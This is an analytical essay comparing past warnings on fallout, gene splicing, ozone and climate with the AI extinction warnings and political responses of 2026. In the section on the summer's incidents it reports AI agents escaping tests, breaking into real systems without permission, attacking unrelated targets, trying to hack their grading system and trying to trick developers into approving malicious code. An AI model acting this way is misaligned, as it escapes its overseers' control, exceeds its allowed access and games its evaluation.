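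In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions. Wald, who had opposed the laboratory, told The Harvard Crimson that the board had "exercised sober judgement", and Meselson praised it too. The council made the recommendations law the next month and rejected a total ban Vellucci wanted, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Cambridge went beyond the national rules by requiring safety training and putting laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw experiments. The fiercest argument at the end was about who would pay for a city biohazards committee, which would cost $11,000 to $24,000 a year.

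After studying a technical dispute for months, a group of non-scientists reached conclusions close to the experts'. That is encouraging, but the case was easy because containment methods already existed, few laboratories needed them, and there was barely a biotechnology industry. The feared accident never happened. By December 1977 the NIH was holding a meeting on loosening its guidelines, which Carlson and Goldhaber (1977) covered in *Recombinant DNA*.

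### Ozone, from a prediction to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are non-toxic, odourless and don't burn, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that this stability was the problem. CFCs would survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone in two steps:

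$$\text{Cl}+\text{O}_3\rightarrow\text{ClO}+\text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO}+\text{O}\rightarrow\text{Cl}+\text{O}_2$$

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

In 1974 nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. The next year DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, bought a full-page advertisement. *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, by the campaign group EIA, quotes it: "Before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence, more facts are needed." Shoppers could act without waiting for more facts, by buying roll-on deodorant instead of spray. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued.

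Over the following decade, according to *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013), scientists documented the build-up of CFCs in the atmosphere and found proof that they broke down there and destroyed ozone. In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply since the 1960s, by as much as 35 percent according to the Science History Institute's *Mario Molina*. Newspapers could now print maps showing the ozone hole. Expeditions led by Susan Solomon traced the loss to CFCs, although the most conclusive measurements came only as governments were signing a treaty.

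Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont had identified a possible substitute, the chemical HFC-134a, long before that, in 1976, and patented a way to make it in 1980. It argues that such substitutes made political action easier. Greenpeace says DuPont suspended its research once Ronald Reagan became president and regulation looked unlikely. Both accounts can be true. A company has little reason to spend money on replacing a profitable product unless it expects the government to restrict that product, so the substitute was partly a result of the threat of regulation.

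In 1987 DuPont was still telling Congress that there was no crisis requiring "unilateral regulation". That wording left room for a treaty that would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors. That September, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by 1999. The next year DuPont announced that it would stop making them, and governments later tightened the agreement to phase them out.

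### Hansen's testimony and the long delay on climate

In November 1987 the climate scientist James Hansen, who directed a NASA research institute, told a Senate committee about global warming. The press paid little attention, according to *Senate Hearing of James E. Hansen (1988)*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. He testified again on June 23, 1988, and made headlines around the world. The weather had changed far more than the science in those seven months. A severe drought had dried up stretches of the Mississippi, and on the day of the hearing the temperature in Washington passed 38°C. According to Grist, Senator Tim Wirth had expected a hearing linked to the drought to attract reporters. In his account, *1988* (Hansen, 2021), Hansen recalls that "nature, science and politics aligned", which sounds much like Kingdon's policy window.

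Hansen first reported, in remarks quoted by Common Dreams (2018), that the Earth was warmer than at any time since records began. He also judged that scientists could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with high confidence. He was 99 percent certain that the warming was a real trend and not chance, but he said that nobody could blame a particular drought on it. Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress* overstates this claim when it describes him as "99 percent certain" that pollution was causing droughts and heat waves.

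Within weeks of Hansen's testimony, members of Congress proposed bills on carbon dioxide, and the United Nations set up its climate panel, the IPCC, the same year. A 1992 treaty set no binding limits on emissions. Congress passed no major climate law until 2022, and that law relied mainly on subsidies, many of which Congress withdrew three years later. By 2024, the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 percent higher than when Hansen testified.

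Oil Change International, a campaign group, blames a long public relations effort by the oil industry to deny the science and delay regulation. There is good evidence for such an effort. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent years telling the public and politicians that the science was too uncertain to justify limits. Its own scientific advisers told it in a 1995 draft that the basic science could not be denied.

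The campaign can't explain the whole delay. In 1988 fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and most of their uses had no cheap replacement. Governments that accepted the science also moved slowly, including some in countries where the coalition had little influence. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent during the 2010s, and countries installed far more of them, even though fossil fuel companies were still lobbying hard.

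### What separated quick action from slow

| | Fallout | Gene splicing | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | 1957 | 1974 | 1974 | 1988 |
| First major rule | 1963 | 1976 | 1987 | None binding on all large emitters |
| Measured evidence | Strontium in milk and teeth | None | Ozone loss, from 1985 | Rising temperatures |
| Remedy | Test underground | Safer laboratories | Substitute chemicals | Replace most energy sources |
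| Who had to change | Three governments | A few dozen laboratories | A few chemical companies | Nearly everyone |
| Opponents | Weapons laboratories, military chiefs | Few | CFC producers | Fossil fuel companies and many others |

Evidence of harm mattered less than one might expect. Scientists got rules on gene splicing without showing that it had hurt anyone, while climate scientists waited decades for rules despite a record of rising temperatures. Measurements seem to have helped most when someone denied the danger, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with fallout and DuPont did with ozone depletion.

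The explanation that best fits the outcomes is that warnings led to action when the remedy required little sacrifice. The generals could go on testing, biologists could go on splicing genes, and DuPont could sell new refrigerants in place of the old. The fallout and ozone warnings also met opposition, but opponents gave up more easily once they could keep most of what they wanted. The oil industry had no such option in 1988.

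An agreement is easier to negotiate and police when there are few producers. Opposition is also easier to organise, since a handful of companies can split the cost of a lobbying campaign. Having few producers probably helps mainly when there is a remedy they can accept.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so few companies can do it. AI meets the condition of having few producers about as well as CFCs did, but perhaps not for long. Pauling's three nuclear powers had become five by the end of 1964, and once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with suitable computers can run it.

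Only some of AI's harms can be measured. The break-in at Hugging Face was documented, and people can count lost jobs or read their electricity bills. But as Cotra noted, there is still no agreed way to measure the danger of losing control of AI. Families in St. Louis could collect evidence from their children when the government did not. Members of the public can test a released AI model, but they can't collect similar evidence about how an unreleased one behaves.

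The cost of addressing AI risks depends on the remedy. Safety plans and incident reports are cheap, and California already requires them. A long pause in training would cost the companies a great deal, and governments would find it hard to verify. Training takes place inside buildings, so like an underground nuclear test it is harder to detect than an explosion in the atmosphere, although large data centres are hard to hide and use a lot of power. Opponents are also well organised, as their spending in the 2026 elections showed, though Anthropic funded the other side. Modest rules for AI therefore look more like the ozone case, and a halt to frontier training more like the climate case.

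Americans lost much of their interest in the dangers of nuclear weapons after the 1963 test ban reduced fallout, although the weapons remained. Voters might similarly lose interest in AI once companies have dealt with complaints about data centres, even if the models are still dangerous.

### How four cases can mislead

Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and four cases can show at most four of them. The affordable remedy stands out partly because climate was the only case without one. Climate also had the most producers and the most determined opponents, so any of these three differences could explain the delay.

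People also remember these warnings because they were right or led to action. In 1976 American health officials warned that a strain of swine flu found at an army base might cause a pandemic like that of 1918. The government responded within weeks and vaccinated more than 40 million people by December. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some recipients developed a rare paralysis. Including more false alarms among the cases would make quick action look less attractive.

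The length of a delay depends on where one starts counting. Scientific advisers warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965, and counting from then would add 23 years to the delay in the climate case. Hindsight also affects judgments about the conditions, such as whether an affordable remedy existed. In 1975 DuPont was warning that regulating CFCs could destroy a valuable industry, and nobody could yet show that the company was wrong, although CFCs now seem to have had an affordable replacement all along. Anyone judging today whether AI risks have an affordable remedy faces the same uncertainty.

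## The warnings of September 2026 and what followed

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to him, those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct.

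Dozens of members of Congress called for action that week, and by the end of the month President Trump had signed a safety agreement with six AI companies. But the agreement was voluntary, and by early December Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI.

### A summer of escaped agents

Many of Coxon's readers had already heard of AI systems getting out of control. Within about a week of each other that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to the Associated Press's report on the resignation, carried by Fortune in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) mentions two more cases, in which agents took over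 a German wiki and tried to trick software developers into approving malicious code.

People who warned about AI in 2026 could cite these incidents as evidence. In 2023 the signers of the extinction statement were mostly worried about systems that nobody had built yet. Three years later, a worried researcher could cite a break-in that the company responsible had admitted. Engagious' conservative groups found that kind of event more persuasive than an executive's fears.

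The incidents are good evidence that AI agents sometimes do things their developers never asked for, including attacking other people's computers. They are much weaker evidence that a future system will kill everyone, because that conclusion also assumes that capabilities will keep growing quickly and that safeguards won't keep up. Experts disagree about both assumptions.

Criticising AI companies had also become safer for politicians. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had welcomed data centres to their states. Lichtenberg reported that both moved over the summer to pause or restrict the centres.

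### What Coxon and Hubinger knew, and what they believed

Coxon's argument was narrower than many of the headlines. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he didn't call the safety work at either company fake. He thought it was inadequate to the competitive pressure, because researchers who see the dangers keep working in the belief that a rival will move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

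Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, was one of the few commentators to separate the parts of this. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he accepted Coxon as a witness to what people at the two companies were thinking. He considered other parts of the thread speculative or outside Coxon's expertise, and complained that the media rarely make the distinction. The main claims can be sorted like this:

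| Claim | Kind of claim | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Testimony about colleagues | Ask them (several agreed in public) |
| Executives are more afraid in private than they tell the press | Testimony about private conversations | Find another witness |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Hubinger's testimony about his own field of work | Ask Anthropic for the plan |
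| AI systems will soon be able to hack anything | Prediction | Test each new model |
| The chance of extinction within a decade is above 10 percent | Hubinger's personal estimate | No known method |

Hubinger's remark about the missing plan deserves more weight than his percentage. He wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one. He leads that work, so he would know if there was a plan, and the admission could only embarrass an employer that was preparing to sell shares. But the remark doesn't show how soon such a plan will be needed. Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low, TechSpot reported. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones with less and less human help.

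His percentage also covers a different period from Coxon's warning. Coxon was writing about the end of the decade, a little over four years away, and Hubinger about the next ten years. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk in the first 4.3 years would be

$$1-(1-0.10)^{4.3/10}\approx 0.044$$

or about 4 percent. This isn't Hubinger's forecast, since he put the ten-year figure above 10 percent and may expect the danger to be concentrated in particular years. But it shows how far apart two people can be while agreeing that AI "could" kill everyone by 2030. Someone who put the chance at 1 percent could agree as well.

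Other insiders supported Coxon to different degrees. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction could happen within a few years, and his colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote only that the time called for "extreme caution". These replies confirm what Coxon reported about his colleagues' beliefs. They are much weaker evidence that the beliefs are true, because people who work together and read the same research don't reach their conclusions independently.

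Coxon's critics attacked his experience. TechSpot reported that he moved to Anthropic in July 2026, which would give him about two months there, while Axios reported four. Either way, he had little direct knowledge of Anthropic, so the replies from people who had worked there longer mattered more. He had been at OpenAI for much longer, but nobody as senior as Hubinger confirmed what he wrote about that company.

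### How many people the warning reached

The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. But X counts views, and can count the same person more than once, so the number of people must have been lower. The first post had 169 million views by September 13, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026).

That first post announced the resignation and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". The claim that AI could kill everyone came in a later post, which had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on September 10, less than a quarter of the first post's total by then. Most people who saw the resignation on X may therefore have missed the claim that alarmed Congress, unless they came across it in the news. Zeteo describes the thread as dominating headlines and cable news, and Coxon soon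 repeated his warning to the television presenter Anderson Cooper.

The thread's reach was partly planned. Sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo considers this an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish it. Planning of this kind has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

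In paddo's view, the thread spread because senior people at the companies confirmed it, which nobody had done for earlier resignations. The confirmation would certainly have helped reporters, who could now quote a current employee. But Hubinger replied within hours, and the first post was already spreading quickly that night, so it's hard to tell how much of the audience came because of him.

### Congress looks for something to do

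On September 9 Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that Washington needed to "wake up and take this seriously". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate committee overseeing the Commerce Department, pointed on television to legislation on AI's catastrophic risks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

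Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by September 11 dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Congress has 535 voting members. A bill needs 218 votes in the House if everyone is present, and usually 60 in the Senate, so a few dozen legislators can get an issue discussed but can't pass a bill on their own.

They also proposed different measures. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems so that a person could shut them down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee, a temporary committee set up to study one subject.

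Of these, the kill switch is the easiest to explain to voters, but it works only if someone notices the trouble in time and the system is still running on machines its developer controls. OpenAI's agents, for example, had got into another company's servers. A pause would do more about the danger Coxon described, and he had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. But it would also cost the companies far more and draw far more opposition. The select committee offered no remedy, which may be why people who disagreed about the danger could support it.

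A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. But the Democrat liked the idea of a select committee because its staff could learn about AI so that other committees' staff wouldn't have to. Moran, a Republican, was cautious even though he had co-sponsored the kill switch legislation. He wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for deliberate policymaking.

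House Republican leaders showed no sign of hurry. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote only on a narrow bill about data centres. After that week's recess, the House was due to meet for just four more days before the election. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had officials' full attention and the kill-switch bill was ready, but the House had almost no time to vote on it and its leaders didn't want to.

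Trump went further and said on September 10 that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction, according to BNN Bloomberg. Because a president can veto a bill and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him, his indifference was a bigger obstacle than any single legislator's.

British politicians also took up the warnings. A former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. In the same week, the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place before it was too late.

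### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. That incident is now publicly documented. He also fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but this is a forecast.

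He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that the other side is complying.

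Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second is harder because competitors who agree to limit what they develop may break antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. The third step faces the same verification problem that delayed the nuclear test ban.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. In his view, current models are more useful for this, and studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who signed the 2023 letter might reply that a pause then would have left more time now. But anyone proposing a pause has to answer his question about what researchers would do with the time.

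Amodei and Coxon agreed much more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon was willing to consider a ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". They also differed on who should decide. Coxon objected to a private company launching the last stage of AI development from its own Slack channels, whereas Amodei's first step left Anthropic to set its own pace with evaluators watching.

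Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' essays, made this his main objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), written five days later. He agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But he did not want the industry to police itself, and he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares and had told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay.

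A slowdown would benefit the leading company if it kept all companies in their current order, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated one need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". But it would also benefit everyone else if the danger is real. It is more useful to ask whether Anthropic accepted burdens that its rivals did not. It did let evaluators in, although the redactions in METR's report two months later showed that Anthropic still controlled what the public could read.

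### The agreement at the White House

On September 29, nineteen days after dismissing the idea of extinction, Trump met the heads of the leading technology companies at the White House and signed an agreement on "Super Intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord between the president and six companies on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

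The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Independent audits are a substantial promise on paper, and California's law does not require them. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise pays no fine, and it can usually choose its auditor and decide what the auditor may publish. Internal controls depend on employees who are willing to report problems, and two days after the signing the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers.

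Trump signed the safety accord even though he saw no danger. The election was five weeks away, and in early October most voters told Reuters/Ipsos that his administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough. V. O. Key's idea of latent opinion may explain the decision. Trump had little to lose from an accord that cost the industry almost nothing, and it gave him an answer if something went wrong. He may equally have wanted to head off stricter rules from Congress or the states.

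Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation. In the same month, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline is much less than an agreement to slow down, but the two governments would need a way to tell each other about accidents before they could trust each other with more.

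### Did the warnings change public opinion?

In *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, Garfinkle (2026) argued that the message was not new, but that people were finally scared enough to believe it. The polls support this view for part of the American public.

The best long series comes from YouGov, which has asked Americans since 2023 whether they are concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares that year with September 2026:

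| | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023, but the share of worried conservatives has not changed since, while the share of worried liberals has risen by 19 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar divide by party in a later poll, conducted from September 18 to 21, in which 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

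Part of this divide probably opened before Coxon resigned. In March 2026, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The question didn't mention AI, so the percentages aren't comparable with September's, but the parties already differed in the same direction.

General unease about AI had hardly changed in the three years before the episode. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, then stayed between 50 and 52 percent until June 2026. Neither the resignations of 2024 nor the one in February 2026 changed that share. Pew last asked in late June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so its next reading will combine the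 effects of the summer's events, the warnings and the campaign.

Comparing polls that asked different questions can give almost any answer:

| Subject | Before the warnings | After | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | 71% (Economist/YouGov, May) | 64% (AP-NORC, October) | −7 |
| Worry about human survival | 41% (YouGov, March) | 73% (Quinnipiac, September) | +32 |

These figures probably differ because the pollsters worded their questions differently and recruited different people, not because the warnings made people much more afraid of extinction and less worried about the speed of development. The May figure comes from Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The 73 percent in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) answered a question about a threat from future AI, and YouGov's 41 percent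 answered the one about "a technology".

These polls are more useful for showing what people wanted done. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that respondents were much more worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI itself threatening humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which puts them closer to Amodei's position than to Sanders's.

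YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings, found that worry was also rising in Britain. The American election campaign is unlikely to explain this, although British newspapers had covered the same incidents.

### Why two polls can't isolate one post

Between any two American surveys, one in the spring and one in late September, several things happened. Write *w* for the effect of the warnings, *i* for that of the summer's incidents and *c* for that of the election campaign, with its advertisements about AI and data centres. The change in opinion is then

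$$\Delta_{\text{US}} = w+i+c$$

A poll measures only the total. If concern rose by 10 points, the warnings might account for all of it or none.

Comparing the United States with Britain, which had no midterm campaign, could isolate the effect of the campaign but couldn't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the incidents. If the warnings and incidents affected both countries equally, the British change was *w* + *i* and the American change was *w* + *i* + *c*. Subtracting the British change from the American one leaves *c*, the effect of the campaign. With a rise of 10 points in the United States and 7 in Britain, the campaign would account for 3 points, and the other 7 would still combine the effects of the warnings and the incidents.

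A better method, if a pollster happened to be interviewing people throughout that week, would be to compare answers from September 7 with answers from September 9. The incidents and the campaign would barely have changed in those two days. *Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, a 2020 article by Jordi Muñoz and colleagues, sets out the rules for such comparisons. The result would still combine the effects of Coxon's thread, Hubinger's reply and the news coverage, and people who answer a survey promptly often differ from those who need reminding. It would also measure only the first reaction, and in the experiment by King and his colleagues, the effect of news coverage disappeared within a week.

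The warning and the incident may not have had separate effects. If people believed Coxon because they had already read about Hugging Face, then the warning's effect depended on the incident, and the incident might have faded from attention without the warning. In that case, the points could not be divided between the two.

None of these polls shows that AI became a priority. The share of Gallup respondents who named technology as the country's most important problem was still 1 percent that month.

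### What had become law by December

In early December 2026, the American laws on frontier AI were those of California and New York. Both dated from 2025, before Coxon's warning, and grew out of the debate that the warnings of 2023 had started. If a law takes as long to follow the warnings of 2026, it will arrive in 2028.

The most serious effort in Congress was the Senate negotiation over a federal power to block unsafe models. Coxon's resignation had reportedly done much to motivate it. Three months later the talks had produced no law, and Congress had not passed the kill switch or the pause either.

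Meanwhile, Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of this provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

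To meet the court requirement, a government lawyer would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent without any agreed measure of the danger, using information that the company held, before a judge who had probably never seen such a case. But a government that could block any model without proof could use that power to punish a company it disliked. How much proof to require is the kind of detail that Culpepper expects companies to settle in private, and the public learned of it only through a leak.

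In September Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, had told Solender that regulating AI was "so straightforward" because everyone wanted it, including the industry. The leaked draft suggests it is less straightforward than that, since a company can want regulation but prefer a version that rarely stops it from releasing a model.

In November Amodei presented what he called an early outline of possible legislation. Under its five principles, companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves, so that the process never became fully automatic, and would slow frontier development more generally. He described some similar voluntary steps by Anthropic, and repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. A legal limit on the speed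 of AI self-improvement would go well beyond anything in California's law. Its effect would depend on how the law defined that speed, which METR could estimate only roughly even with Anthropic's internal data.

Bills that have not passed by January 3, 2027 expire with the current Congress. Several Democrats had always planned to wait for the next one. Joe Morelle of New York wanted AI to be "one of our top priorities in the next Congress", and Democrats won the midterms, which gave them the chance to make it one. But Trump will still be president, and most bills will need Republican votes in the Senate.

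A House select committee faces neither obstacle, since the House can create one by a simple majority. In September Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had not decided whether to create one. Most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support, though some members disliked it because the new panel might take work from existing committees. The House set up a similar committee on the climate crisis in 2019, after Democrats won a majority. That committee published a long plan the next year, but it could neither send bills to the House floor nor issue subpoenas. A committee on AI with the same limits could hold hearings with Coxon and Hubinger and recommend a law. If the House also gave it subpoena power, it could demand the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

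## Whether public debate makes decisions about AI more legitimate

President Trump's safety accord with six AI companies affects many people who had no say in it. Although Trump was elected, the executives were not, and Congress never voted on the text. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials are making such decisions in private meetings, without political accountability. This objection is about democratic legitimacy, which a decision has when the people bound by it have reason to accept it as made in their name.

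### Influence, process and results

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' influence on a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the process in between. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge a process by whether policymakers answer for what they do, whether outsiders can see how they decide, and whether they listen to a wide range of groups. Political scientists often assume that good results can make up for little participation, and the reverse. Schmidt and Wood think a good process can replace neither, though a bad one can discredit both. (An open and honest committee that writes a useless AI law has still written a useless law.)

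Disclosure most directly increases citizens' influence, because voters can't question a candidate about a danger they have never heard of. It also improves the process by letting outsiders see who decided what. But accountability, as Schmidt and Wood define it, also requires a discussion of the information and the possibility of a penalty, and a system card provides only the information. Disclosure may improve results when outsiders catch mistakes, as METR did in Anthropic's February risk report, but it makes them worse if it helps an attacker.

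People cannot authorise a risk that others hide from them. A patient who signs a form for a knee operation hasn't agreed to an experimental drug that the surgeon didn't mention. Kennedy made the same point about nuclear fallout. Still, democracies do authorise some secrets. Voters don't know what their spies are doing, but they know that spy agencies exist, and elected legislators set the limits. *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, argued that secrecy can be justified only through a process that isn't itself secret. METR's assessment of Anthropic partly meets this standard, since readers knew that the company had removed evidence. But the company and the evaluator had settled the rules for removing it between themselves. A public law on what AI companies may withhold would come closer to Thompson's standard.

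The White House accord does poorly on process. Austin reports that Trump had earlier threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against the companies if they tried to slow AI development. The morning after the signing, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who had attended, revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signers. Outsiders can't tell how much the companies signed out of agreement with the terms and how much out of fear of refusing.

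Austin also calls the administration's policy undemocratic because it goes against the polls. This argument is less convincing because polls aren't elections, and most Americans who wanted slower AI development prioritized other issues when they voted in November.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate incident reports and pre-release tests. According to Austin, they modelled it on the body that American stockbrokers fund to police themselves. A federal regulator oversees that body, but nobody oversees the AI companies' version. It may produce better safety standards and more information, but citizens who dislike its decisions will have no official to vote out.

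### Lippmann's doubt and Dewey's reply

More information helps only if people can make sense of it. The American journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that they could. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argued that people react to pictures in their heads, assembled from scraps of news, because they have neither the time nor the access to check the facts. He wanted specialists to supply officials with reliable information. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he gave ordinary citizens an even smaller role. He thought they couldn't work out a policy, but that in a crisis they could judge which side was behaving arbitrarily and support the other.

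On this view, a voter needs no knowledge of machine learning to ask whether Anthropic let evaluators publish what they found, or why the company's public account of its progress was vaguer than its private one. But the voter shouldn't try to decide whether that progress has doubled in speed.

The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but rejected his remedy. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he argued that experts who govern without the public lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve and become a class with interests of their own. He compared the expert to a shoemaker, who knows best how to mend a shoe but needs the wearer to say where it pinches. Dewey wanted better methods of debate, and he wanted researchers to spread their findings widely enough that ordinary people could use them.

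Dewey's reply to Lippmann works well for some AI risks. Parents whose children confide in chatbots know things that engineers don't, and so do people who live next to a data centre. It works badly for extinction, because nobody has experienced it, and by the time the public felt the harm it would be too late to act. On that risk Lippmann's doubt is hard to answer. But Dewey's suspicion of experts as a class applies even more strongly, because many of the people who know most about frontier models own shares in the companies that build them.

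Experts can also miss questions that matter to everyone else. The Cambridge review board, for example, proposed putting laboratory technicians on safety committees, which the national rules had not provided for. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued in The Conversation in 2023 that the scientists at Asilomar would probably have discussed cost and access if they had consulted more widely, and that this might have made today's gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease affordable. However, a discussion in 1975 seems unlikely to have changed drug prices half a century later.

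### Who decides how much risk to accept

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a compromise in which citizens choose the aims of society, while politicians and experts work out the means. In a 2012 essay, *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens*, he also lets experts rule out policies that depend on theories no competent expert accepts, which leaves politicians and citizens to choose among the rest.

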